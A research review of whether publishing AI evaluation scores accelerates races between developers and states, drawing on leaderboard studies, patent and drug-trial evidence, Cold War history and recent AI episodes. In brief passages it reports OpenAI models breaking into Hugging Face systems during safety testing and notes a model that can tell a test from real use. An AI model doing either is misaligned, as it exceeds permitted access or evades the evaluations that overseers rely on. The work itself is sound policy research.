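An experiment to test the effect of publishing assessments would keep the race the same and vary only what players learn about their rival. One group would see only its own progress. A second would also see the rival's progress every few rounds, with some measurement error, as in a benchmark score. A third would see the rival's safety choices as well. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of publishing scores. Comparing the second and third would show whether seeing a careful rival calms players or seeing a careless one makes them careless too.

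Players would need to control speed and care separately. They could pay for faster progress, as a company buys chips, and choose how much testing to do. A disaster would wipe out both players' earnings. The experimenter would randomly assign players to start level, slightly apart or far apart, to test whether near ties are as dangerous as the one-shot models imply. In a further version, other participants would act as investors and choose which company to fund, with or without published scores. This would test whether publication affects the race mainly through investment.

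Such a study wouldn't need to be large. In the existing race, participants' rates of unsafe play had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, a comparison of two groups of 90 to 180 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of publication, depending on how similarly the two players in a pair behave. The existing race had enough participants for that comparison. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about four times as many people, and testing each starting gap separately would multiply the number again.

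## Field evidence from other contests, industries and technology races

Economists have studied part of this question on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions. A company or public body supplies data, such as insurance records, and offers a prize for the program that best predicts some outcome. A public leaderboard shows every team's scores during the contest. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) worked out how the same contests would go without the leaderboard.

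### Prediction contests with and without a leaderboard

Lemus and Marshall studied 57 contests, which had an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of about 890 teams. All 57 had a leaderboard, so they couldn't be compared with contests that had none. Instead, Lemus and Marshall modelled each team's decision after a submission to quit or put effort into another attempt. They used the teams' actual behaviour to estimate their abilities and how much effort an attempt took, then calculated what the teams would have done if each had seen only its own scores.

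According to these calculations, a leaderboard raises the number of submissions by about 21% (standard error about 9 points) and the best score by 1.7%. The extra submissions come mainly from strong teams. Without a leaderboard, a team may stop at a good score because it doesn't know that it needs a better one to win. In about a fifth of the contests, though, the leaderboard makes the best score worse.

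These results depend on the model, so Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment with 220 students at the University of Illinois. They split the students into 44 ten-day contests of five, all with the same task and a $50 gift card for the winner, and randomly chose half of the contests to have a leaderboard. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages and differences.

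| Average per contest | Leaderboard | No leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who took part, out of five | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Submissions | 39 | 8 |
| Best score | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Part of this difference in submissions may have nothing to do with rivals. Lemus and Marshall write that players in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback. If those students couldn't see even their own scores, they had little reason to keep adjusting their predictions. The 21% estimate is a better guide to the effect of a public ranking because it assumes that players always see their own scores.

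Strong and weak teams reacted differently to the leaderboard. Across the 57 contests, a team one standard deviation further behind the best score was 2.8 percentage points more likely to quit, but among teams in the top quarter the distance made almost no difference. When somebody clearly beat the previous best score, teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more in the next stretch of the contest, while the rest submitted about 4% less. Teams finish in the top ten partly because they keep submitting, so this comparison probably exaggerates the contrast. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016), in *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, found a similar split in 755 programming contests with random assignment, where extra competitors made most people perform worse and the most skilled perform better.

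If AI developers behave the same way, public rankings would make leading companies work harder and encourage weaker ones to leave, as the patent-race models predict. Lemus and Marshall find the largest effects where attempts cost a lot relative to the prize and where strong players' scores vary widely, so that the lead changes often. The lead in AI also changes often, and attempts are very expensive, but the prize is also enormous. However, the 21% figure compares having a ranking with knowing nothing about rivals' results, so it is more relevant to scores for internal models than to scores for released ones.

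Kaggle contestants can neglect whether their program works on new data, much as AI developers in a race might skip safety tests. A team can tune its program to the public score until it fits that test and little else. Kaggle therefore calculates public scores from one part of the test data and picks the winner using another part. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site, points out that a team could in theory lead for a month and finish last.

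That rarely happened in Lemus and Marshall's contests. The public leader won 29 of the 57, and a team in the public top three won 45, though one winner had ranked 54th. Chasing the public score mostly produced real improvement, probably in part because teams knew that a hidden test would decide the prize. Developers who compete on a benchmark with published questions don't face a hidden test.

### Earlier publication of patents

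A leaderboard shows how well a rival is doing, while a patent application also explains how the rival did it. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. A 1999 law required it to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Inventors could opt out if they gave up foreign protection. Before the law passed, 26 Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and stifle invention.

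*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) examines the law's effect using inventions with patent applications in both the United States and Europe, where the patent office had always published applications at 18 months. For each invention, the paper compares how often later inventors cited the US application and its European twin, before and after the law. Because twins describe the same invention, a change in the difference in their citations is probably due to the law and not to the quality of the invention.

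In the 2022 working paper, which covers more than 316,000 US applications, Hegde and colleagues report that after the law, US patents received about 15% more citations over ten years, and early citations arrived 25–29% sooner. Very similar inventions became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. This suggests that inventors who saw a rival's work avoided repeating it.

Rivals also seem to have done more research overall. Firms raised their research spending by about 4% for every 16 months by which the law brought forward publication of their patents. This estimate compares firms in fields where patents took a long time with firms in faster fields, so it is more vulnerable to other differences between fields than the comparison of twins is. Some rivals licensed inventions instead. Hegde and Luo (2018) found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that, after the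 law, licensing deals in biomedicine happened about 10 months sooner.

The effect on citations was largest in fields where patents had taken longest to appear and where more applicants opted out of early publication, so disclosure had the most effect in fields where rivals had previously had the least information.

The increase in research spending is harder to apply to AI. Rivals learn a method from a patent application, and they also learn what to avoid, because the patent then gives its owner the right to stop them from copying it. They learn neither from a benchmark score, so the patent evidence is a better guide to the effects of publishing technical papers than of publishing scores. The patent evidence also doesn't show whether inventors became more or less careful.

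### News of a rival's failed drug trial

Most published scores show successes, whereas *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examines how drug companies reacted to their rivals' failures. The study follows 10,639 projects, each a drug for a particular disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Companies have to register trials publicly and generally announce when they abandon a drug, so competitors learn about failures quickly.

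Krieger looked at projects of the same age aimed at the same disease, and compared those whose rival had recently failed to those without such news. The comparison works if nobody could predict when the rival would fail. The data support this, since companies did not start abandoning more projects in the nine months before news of a rival's failure.

| Drug that failed | Rate at which companies abandoned their own projects in the next six months |
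| --- | --- |
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 18% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

When a rival's drug failed, companies mostly took the news as a warning about an approach they shared. The failure also left more of the market for them, but this encouraged them to continue only where there were few competitors. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal. By Krieger's rough estimate, learning from competitors shortened the total time that companies spent on phase II trials by 3.7% and redirected more than $2 billion. Companies in the last stage of trials reacted less, presumably because they had more evidence of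 their own.

Drug trials are the best evidence here that published bad news can make rivals stop. Most trials that close do so because the drug seems unsafe or ineffective. AI developers also use methods similar to one another's, so a report that a common training method makes models unreliable could lead several of them to drop it.

A drug company that learns its approach is unsafe has little to gain by continuing, because regulators will probably reject the drug. AI developers, by contrast, generally don't need a regulator's approval to sell a model. As in Ding's example, they can also take news of a dangerous capability as a sign that a rival has made valuable progress.

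### Protein structures and the quality of rushed work

Careless work is hard to measure in most industries. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures it in structural biology, where researchers compete to be the first to publish a protein's structure. They grow crystals of the protein, take X-ray measurements and then adjust a model of the structure until it fits the measurements. Extra time can produce a better model. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, checks the accuracy of every structure with the same software, so Hill and Stein could compare careful and hasty work objectively.

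They predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using facts that researchers knew before they started. They compared structures near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th). The promising structures were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Researchers finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

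Quality might be lower for promising proteins because they are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the archive and who care less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, which suggests that competition caused much of the decline. In a survey experiment, scientists from several fields also said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a very competitive project.

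Teams in this field can't see each other's progress. This evidently doesn't stop them from cutting corners, because the possibility of an unseen rival is enough to make them hurry. Hill and Stein can't show whether publishing progress would help. In the one-shot race models, that depends partly on how close the rivals are.

The harm in this case was mostly repairable. Other researchers later solved many of the poor structures again, at an estimated cost of $1.5–8.8 billion since 1971. A developer that releases a dangerous model too early may not be able to repair the harm.

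### The missile gap and Sputnik

Governments have raced for technologies with much higher stakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their race model with four cases. The cases differ in how far apart the competitors were, or believed they were, and in whether they could see each other's capabilities.

| Case | Capabilities | Gap | Risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
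| US–Soviet missile race | Hidden | Large | High |
| Space race after Sputnik | Public | Small | High |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Hidden | Small | Low |
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty | Public | Large | Low |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but it had four in 1961, when the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and his co-authors attribute the American build-up to the false belief that the United States was far behind.

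They attribute the space race to a true demonstration, the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he made it a priority again after the launch proved how advanced the Soviet programme was. The first US satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

Other histories show that the two cases were closely connected. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces the missile gap to a successful Soviet missile test in August 1957 and to Sputnik, launched on the same type of rocket. By late November, according to NASA's *60 years ago*, a Senate subcommittee had begun six weeks of hearings on the supposed gap. According to another NASA history, many people took Sputnik as confirmation that the Soviet Union had a missile ready for use.

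Accurate information about what a Soviet rocket could do encouraged a false belief about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Readers of a benchmark score could make a similar mistake by inferring that the developer has a stronger model in reserve.

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (1986), Howard Stoertz, who worked on the US estimates, recalls that the United States couldn't search enough Soviet territory to check them until 1961. Early that year, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined satellite photographs and found none of the large launchers that Soviet missiles needed, according to the volunteer-written Military Wiki.

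Correcting the mistake didn't stop the build-up. Nearly all the increase from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 came after the United States learned the truth. In an intelligence estimate published by the US Office of the Historian, analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only 105–120 working launchers in October 1963. The false belief may have helped to start the American programme, but it can't explain why it continued for so long. AI companies that order chips and build data centres because they overestimate a rival may also carry on after they discover their mistake.

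Sputnik had much of its effect through the American public. The US government already knew that the Soviet Union planned to launch a satellite, and the Eisenhower Library holds a proposed news release from June 1957 about the plan. After the launch, Eisenhower tried to calm people, but many concluded that he was out of touch. In *Sputnik Moments*, former NASA chief historian Roger Launius says that the alarm peaked only two months after the launch. By then the Soviet Union had sent a dog into space, and the first American launch attempt had failed in public.

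Eisenhower responded by spending more on missiles, as the US National Park Service recounts, and by bringing a committee of science advisers into the White House. This is a clear example of publicity making a government hurry when its leader had seen no need to. Publishing AI scores could put similar pressure on officials who already know the results from private briefings. The quick American launch is weaker evidence of acceleration, because engineers must have done most of the work on the satellite and its rocket before Sputnik flew.

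We learn little from either case about how careful the competitors were. Emery-Xu and his co-authors count the missile build-up as a high-risk outcome. In their model, risk comes from neglected safety, but they don't show that engineers on either side skipped precautions, and having more missiles was dangerous for other reasons.

Their account of the wartime atomic bomb fits the model better. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The scientists then showed that this was improbable, but some still worried when the first test went ahead. The scientists were hurrying because they feared Germany would build a bomb. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing to support the project if he had known Germany would fail. Reliable news about a rival can therefore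 remove a reason to rush when that rival is much further behind than people fear.

### South Africa's bombs and the non-proliferation treaty

South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971. It assembled its first bomb in 1979, had six by 1990 and then dismantled them. Emery-Xu and his co-authors argue that secrecy prevented a race, because South Africa's rivals didn't know they had fallen behind and other governments didn't realise how far the programme had advanced. (They call the first bomb thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simpler fission weapons.)

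The secrecy of South Africa's nuclear programme was incomplete, since the United States became suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel when the country refused inspections. It's also unclear who would have joined a race if the programme had been public. The superpowers already had far larger arsenals, so they might have responded with sanctions or an attack. Although secrecy may have prevented a race, it allowed a government to build six nuclear weapons with little interference. A developer that hides a dangerous AI model could likewise avoid alarming its rivals but leave everyone else unable to intervene.

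Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries can see how far behind the nuclear powers they are, so they know that a race would be futile. Even Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build a bomb, have chosen not to. North Korea did start a weapons programme, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to its much greater hostility towards its rivals.

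But the treaty does much more than make a gap visible. Members receive technology, accept inspections and risk retaliation if they break the rules, and any of these could explain their restraint. The inspections check whether a country is secretly using nuclear material for weapons. They don't rank arsenals, so they are closer to the evaluator inside each company that Fudenberg and Koh suggest than to a public leaderboard.

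## Observations of AI developers: scores, releases and rivals' reactions

AI developers rarely say publicly what made them hurry. OpenAI did in September 2026, after one of its internal models solved a famous mathematics problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the dates, the scale of the effort and the news that prompted it.

### A rumour about a mathematical proof

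On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The same day, they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. One of the seven is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time.

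The model ran as thousands of agents, copies that could run code, read saved web pages and send each other messages. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

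The rumour was partly wrong. It grew out of work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, who had solved a version of the question for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof. Altman said OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI says a jump in its own model's performance also encouraged the attempt.

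A rumour was enough to start this effort, which cost millions of dollars, and no published assessment played a part. Keeping results private therefore doesn't guarantee that rivals won't react. An accurate announcement might have provoked a smaller reaction, because OpenAI would have known that nobody had solved Navier–Stokes. But the reaction might have been just as large, because the announcement could also have suggested that a solution was close.

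The episode is weaker evidence about the race to build better models. OpenAI had been training this model since 28 August, so the rumour didn't start its development, and the reported cost was for running the model on mathematics. OpenAI also says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place. The rumour probably did change how soon competitors heard about the model. OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September, 12 hours after Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's results, according to Quanta Magazine. In the announcement, OpenAI told every rival that it had a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

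### Two "code reds"

Developers have also reacted to rivals' products. In late 2022 Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared for the company's search business (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI declared one over Google in a memo on 1 December 2025, shortly after Google launched Gemini 3. Altman told staff that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and delayed other work, including advertising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he also delayed work on autonomous agents.

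Some reports blamed published scores for OpenAI's "code red". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini AI outpaces ChatGPT* points to benchmarks in its headline, but the article says that Altman asked for better personalisation, speed and reliability, which a company fixes when it fears losing users. The Decoder reports that Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, and also that Gemini 3 led many benchmarks. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, played down the code red, calling it a common business practice and "a way of forcing company focus".

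In the memo, Altman also told staff that a forthcoming model beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests and could come out as early as the following week. OpenAI didn't need a public leaderboard to make that comparison. The Decoder describes the launch as accelerated, but none of these reports says that OpenAI cut safety tests to release the model sooner.

| Reaction | What prompted it | Role of published scores |
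| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's code red, 2022 | A rival's product | None reported |
| OpenAI's code red, 2025 | A rival's product and its growing number of users | Named by reporters, alongside other causes |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, 2026 | A rumour, and the performance of OpenAI's own model | None |

No developer in these cases named a rival's published score as the cause. This is weak evidence that scores don't matter, because companies choose which motives to admit and look better citing curiosity than fear of falling behind.

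### Competing for a place on a leaderboard

Developers' behaviour on leaderboards reveals more than their explanations do. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons and 243 models. It found that Arena let developers test unreleased variants of a model under false names and then publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

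A developer that tests many variants can benefit from luck, because every score contains some random error and the highest of several is likely to be too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made both models and competes with the companies they criticise.

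Arena's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical models' scores were within the margin of error, and that any developer may test variants privately. It estimates that picking the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes then remove the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a much larger gain, but their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. The 11-point estimate covers only the gain from luck. A developer that finds a variant voters really prefer keeps its higher score, which LMArena considers a benefit of private testing.

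Meta did more than choose among variants. Arena said in a statement that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Arena has since changed some of its rules, which are set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Developers can still test several variants privately, but Arena marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after release. Arena also promises to publish a list of retired models. It has become a company, which investors valued at nearly $2 billion in January 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Arena sells private tests of unreleased models to the laboratories it ranks.

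One company's preparation of 27 variants shows that leaderboards influence what developers do. But some of this work improves the score more than the model. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related benchmark, up from 23.5% without that data, but showed little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that the benchmark uses an AI judge and isn't representative of Arena. To the extent that developers tune models for voters, a public ranking diverts effort from general capability instead of speeding up its development.

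Outsiders can also easily mistake coincidence for reaction when they look at Arena's rankings. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained the lead a day later. Google can't have built a new model in a day. Singh and colleagues suggest that it was testing several variants at once, so OpenAI's score could have affected only which one Google released and when.

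It's less clear how much rankings matter to the people who choose models. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers at or near the start of their careers. Five had known little or nothing about these leaderboards, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. Only those who worked on language technology felt pressure to compare their results with the top scores. Eight academics don't represent corporate buyers, but the interviews are a reason not to assume that customers follow every change in rank.

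### A crowded frontier

If rankings push developers to catch up with each other, the gaps between models should shrink. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied whether this happens and whether it makes the models more alike.

They first built a mathematical model of the contest. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is

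average over rivals of [Σ *w*ₖ × σ(own capability in *k* − rival's capability in *k*)] − cost of investment,

where *w*ₖ is the weight that users or evaluators give to skill *k*, and σ converts a lead into a chance of winning a comparison. A small improvement changes the most comparisons when two developers are level. On Arena's scale, ten extra points raise the chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points against a level rival, but by only 0.5 points against one that is 400 points behind.

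Developers can compete and still specialize in different skills. In one example, two developers compete in two equally important skills, and each gets four times as much capability as its rival from investing in its stronger skill. In equilibrium, each invests only in that skill. Developers with the same strengths can settle on the same mix of investments. Over time, diminishing returns can narrow gaps in overall performance, because a developer that is behind in a skill still has easy improvements to make.

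Raman and colleagues looked at Arena scores for 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. The gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53% after July 2024, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Use also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models.

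Some differences between developers lasted. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's score in eight categories with the score its overall strength would predict. In 29 of 104 cases, the developer scored higher than predicted in every quarter or lower in every quarter. For example, Cohere was consistently strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was consistently weak in the category for English-language requests.

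Developers also improved more where they were further behind. Across 106 releases of new flagship models by 12 developers, a 10-point larger gap to the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. There are good reasons to doubt that this was a reaction to rivals' scores. The analysis removes whatever is common to all developers in a given category and quarter, which includes most of the variation in the leading score. The remaining variation mainly reflects the developer's own weakness, which a company can find with private tests. A further check by Raman and colleagues supports the same interpretation.

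Part of the 4.8 points may also be a statistical artefact. The analysis compares each developer with its own average in each category over about nine releases. In a series that short, low scores tend to come before improvements even when scores drift at random. Random drift alone could produce about 3 points.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show whether evaluation causes models to converge. Every contest in their study has a leaderboard, and nobody knows how fast the gaps would have closed without one. Developers also share methods, buy similar chips and learn from each other's products, all of which could narrow the gaps. The study shows that many developers now compete near the front, so each has more close rivals to worry about.

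### Less time for outside testers

None of this evidence measures how careful developers are. The main source on that is the testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they had less time with each model before release.

The article doesn't list published scores among the causes. Testers blame the pace of development and the cost of running large tests. They often share one capped connection to a model, so they can't finish thorough tests in the time they have. Good test material can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, says information about a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Chan blames the short testing periods on testers' dependence on companies' goodwill.

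Competition over scores could be one reason for the pace, but no tester quoted in the article makes that connection. The article also doesn't give the number of days each tester had with each model, and without such figures nobody can check whether testing periods shrink after a rival posts a high score. Developers may also be doing more testing themselves while giving outsiders less time. Developers' own tests carry risks too. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during safety testing.

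### Comparing American and Chinese models

Officials have used scores as arguments much more openly than developers have. In 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST, which houses CAISI, announced the results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". Lutnick also said that the weakness of Chinese models showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI was more cautious and called its results preliminary, according to MeriTalk.

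CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, but DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek's technical paper gave yet another figure.

| Basis of the estimate | DeepSeek V4's lag |
| --- | --- |
| Scores that DeepSeek reported, as CAISI interprets them | About 2 months |
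| DeepSeek's own description | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's tests | About 8 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Models can't train on unpublished questions, and CAISI chose its set of tests before it saw the results. An official who had read only DeepSeek's scores would have thought China was much closer to the United States than CAISI's tests suggest. American laboratories had less to learn from CAISI, because they could download DeepSeek V4 and test it themselves.

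According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort from estimates that they were six to twelve months ahead of China. Then, on 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's leaderboard for building web interfaces.

The next day David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, called that ranking "concerning" in posts quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He then criticised bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race."

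This is the clearest case here of someone close to government using a published score to argue against a safety measure. Axios notes that Sacks had argued for the same approach for years, so the case isn't evidence that the score changed anyone's mind. Kimi K3 was also about 40% cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which it outranked among text models, and Moonshot had promised to let anyone download it. Sacks could have made a similar argument from the product alone, although a first-place ranking is easier to cite.

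A week after the release, government testers at UK AISI and CAISI published a less alarming result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American ones at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. When the testers gave it 41 known flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for about 20. These results are consistent with Arena's because building a web page and attacking a network are different skills.

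People still disagreed about how close China was after the official tests. In a letter to the Commerce Department that August, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind. He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on how these models manipulate content. The Decoder reports that the UK institute had earlier estimated the gap for open models in general at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

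Lutnick cited a wide American lead and Sacks a vanishing one, but both used their claim to support the administration's existing policy. Published scores can evidently be used to support either claim. To show that scores affect the race between states, researchers would need to find a decision that changed because of a score, such as lawmakers dropping a safety rule or increasing a budget.

### Separating scores from everything else

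Kimi K3 shows why the effect of publishing assessments is hard to measure. Its ranking, its price and the promise of a downloadable version all became public within about a day. A rival that reacted that week could have been responding to any of them, or to its own tests of the model. Developers would also have competed for customers and capital without a leaderboard, and a new training method or better chips can both raise scores and speed up releases.

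Rivals can learn far more from a released product than from its score. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training their models on millions of exchanges with American models. A developer can also learn from what users do with its product. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a promising research direction from his and Alpöge's work, which they had done partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

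Researchers could isolate the effect of a ranking by comparing rivals' reactions to models that narrowly took first place and models that narrowly missed it. Chance largely decides the order of two models that are almost equally good, so a difference in rivals' behaviour would probably come from the ranking rather than the models' quality. Researchers would have to allow for private testing, because a developer that tests many variants is more likely to end up just ahead.

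There may be too few close results to detect anything but a large effect. Even if all 106 flagship releases in Raman and colleagues' data were close enough to use and split evenly between the two sides, the comparison would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were a little over half a standard deviation or larger. Many of those releases weren't near the top, so the usable number is much smaller.

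The delay between a release and its score could also help separate the effect of the score from that of the product. CAISI and the UK institute published their results on Kimi K3 seven days after its release, so rivals could try the model before they saw the results. If developers usually change their plans when a model comes out, the product is the more likely cause, and if they wait for the scores, publication probably matters. Researchers could also study what happens when a leaderboard adds a category. If publication directs developers' effort, they should start to improve faster in that skill than in similar unranked skills.

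Testers such as Epoch AI could produce stronger evidence by publishing some results immediately and others, chosen at random, a month later. They could then compare how customers, investors and rival developers behaved during that month. For released models, this would measure how much publication adds to what people can find out for themselves.

All these comparisons need records of what developers did, and the companies hold most of those records. The start dates of large training runs and the computing power they used would show changes in speed. The number of days testers had with each model, and any planned tests the company dropped, would show changes in care. Release schedules drafted before and after a rival's announcement, such as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, would be especially useful.

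## The record of use: what governments and the public gain from published results

Officials, safety researchers and people who defend computer networks also read published assessments, and the case for publishing depends on how these readers use them. Before most of the evidence existed, Paul Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that publishing what AI models can and can't do lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, even if it also draws more investment into AI.

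At the time, Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team didn't publish transcripts or details of the systems it had tested, and he wanted it to share more. He claimed that better understanding helps the people who have to respond to AI. He also claimed, separately, that faster progress now does less harm than it seems because later progress slows as a result.

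### What better understanding is worth

Christiano worries that people who underestimate AI systems take too few precautions. A company deciding how well to guard a model against theft, for example, has to judge how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly assumes its model can't tell a test from real use. He also expects dangerous capabilities to drive government policy, so without a dramatic accident, officials would depend heavily on test results.

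He guesses that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent", and that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster development. He calls the second figure a wild guess.

He thinks the harm is small because the people who build AI models already know them well and learn the least from published results. They are also pushing hard, and chips and trained researchers are scarce, so extra enthusiasm adds little. Good ideas spread anyway, as when several people independently found, within two months of GPT-3's release, that it could work through a problem by writing out its reasoning.

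This argument applies better to released models than to internal ones. It also depends on outsiders mostly favouring caution as they learn more, but David Sacks cited Kimi K3's ranking to argue against stricter oversight.

A reader of Christiano's post worried that laboratories would compete to do best on ARC Evals' tests. The reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model, so that officials would learn what AI could do but laboratories would not be ranked. ARC Evals replied that it already published only the number of AI systems that had completed each task. Withholding the model's name would remove much of the publicity that a company gains from a high score, but it would do little to hide the company's identity when only two or three companies could have built the model.

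### Whether early acceleration slows later progress

Christiano also argued that progress would jump if companies neglected agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a long task step by step. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements would go unmade until investors noticed them, and progress would then speed up suddenly. He called this build-up of unmade improvements an overhang. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later.

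He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would be offset by half a day of slower progress later, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also valued later days more, because researchers could then study dangerous systems directly, which he thought made a day at least twice as useful, and because governments would be paying more attention. The table shows the net effect, measured in present days.

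| Days given back later | Later day worth 1 present day | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If each day lost now returns half a day later, and later days are worth twice as much, the gain equals the loss. Christiano was therefore ambivalent about faster progress on agents and advised against pursuing it as a way to improve safety.

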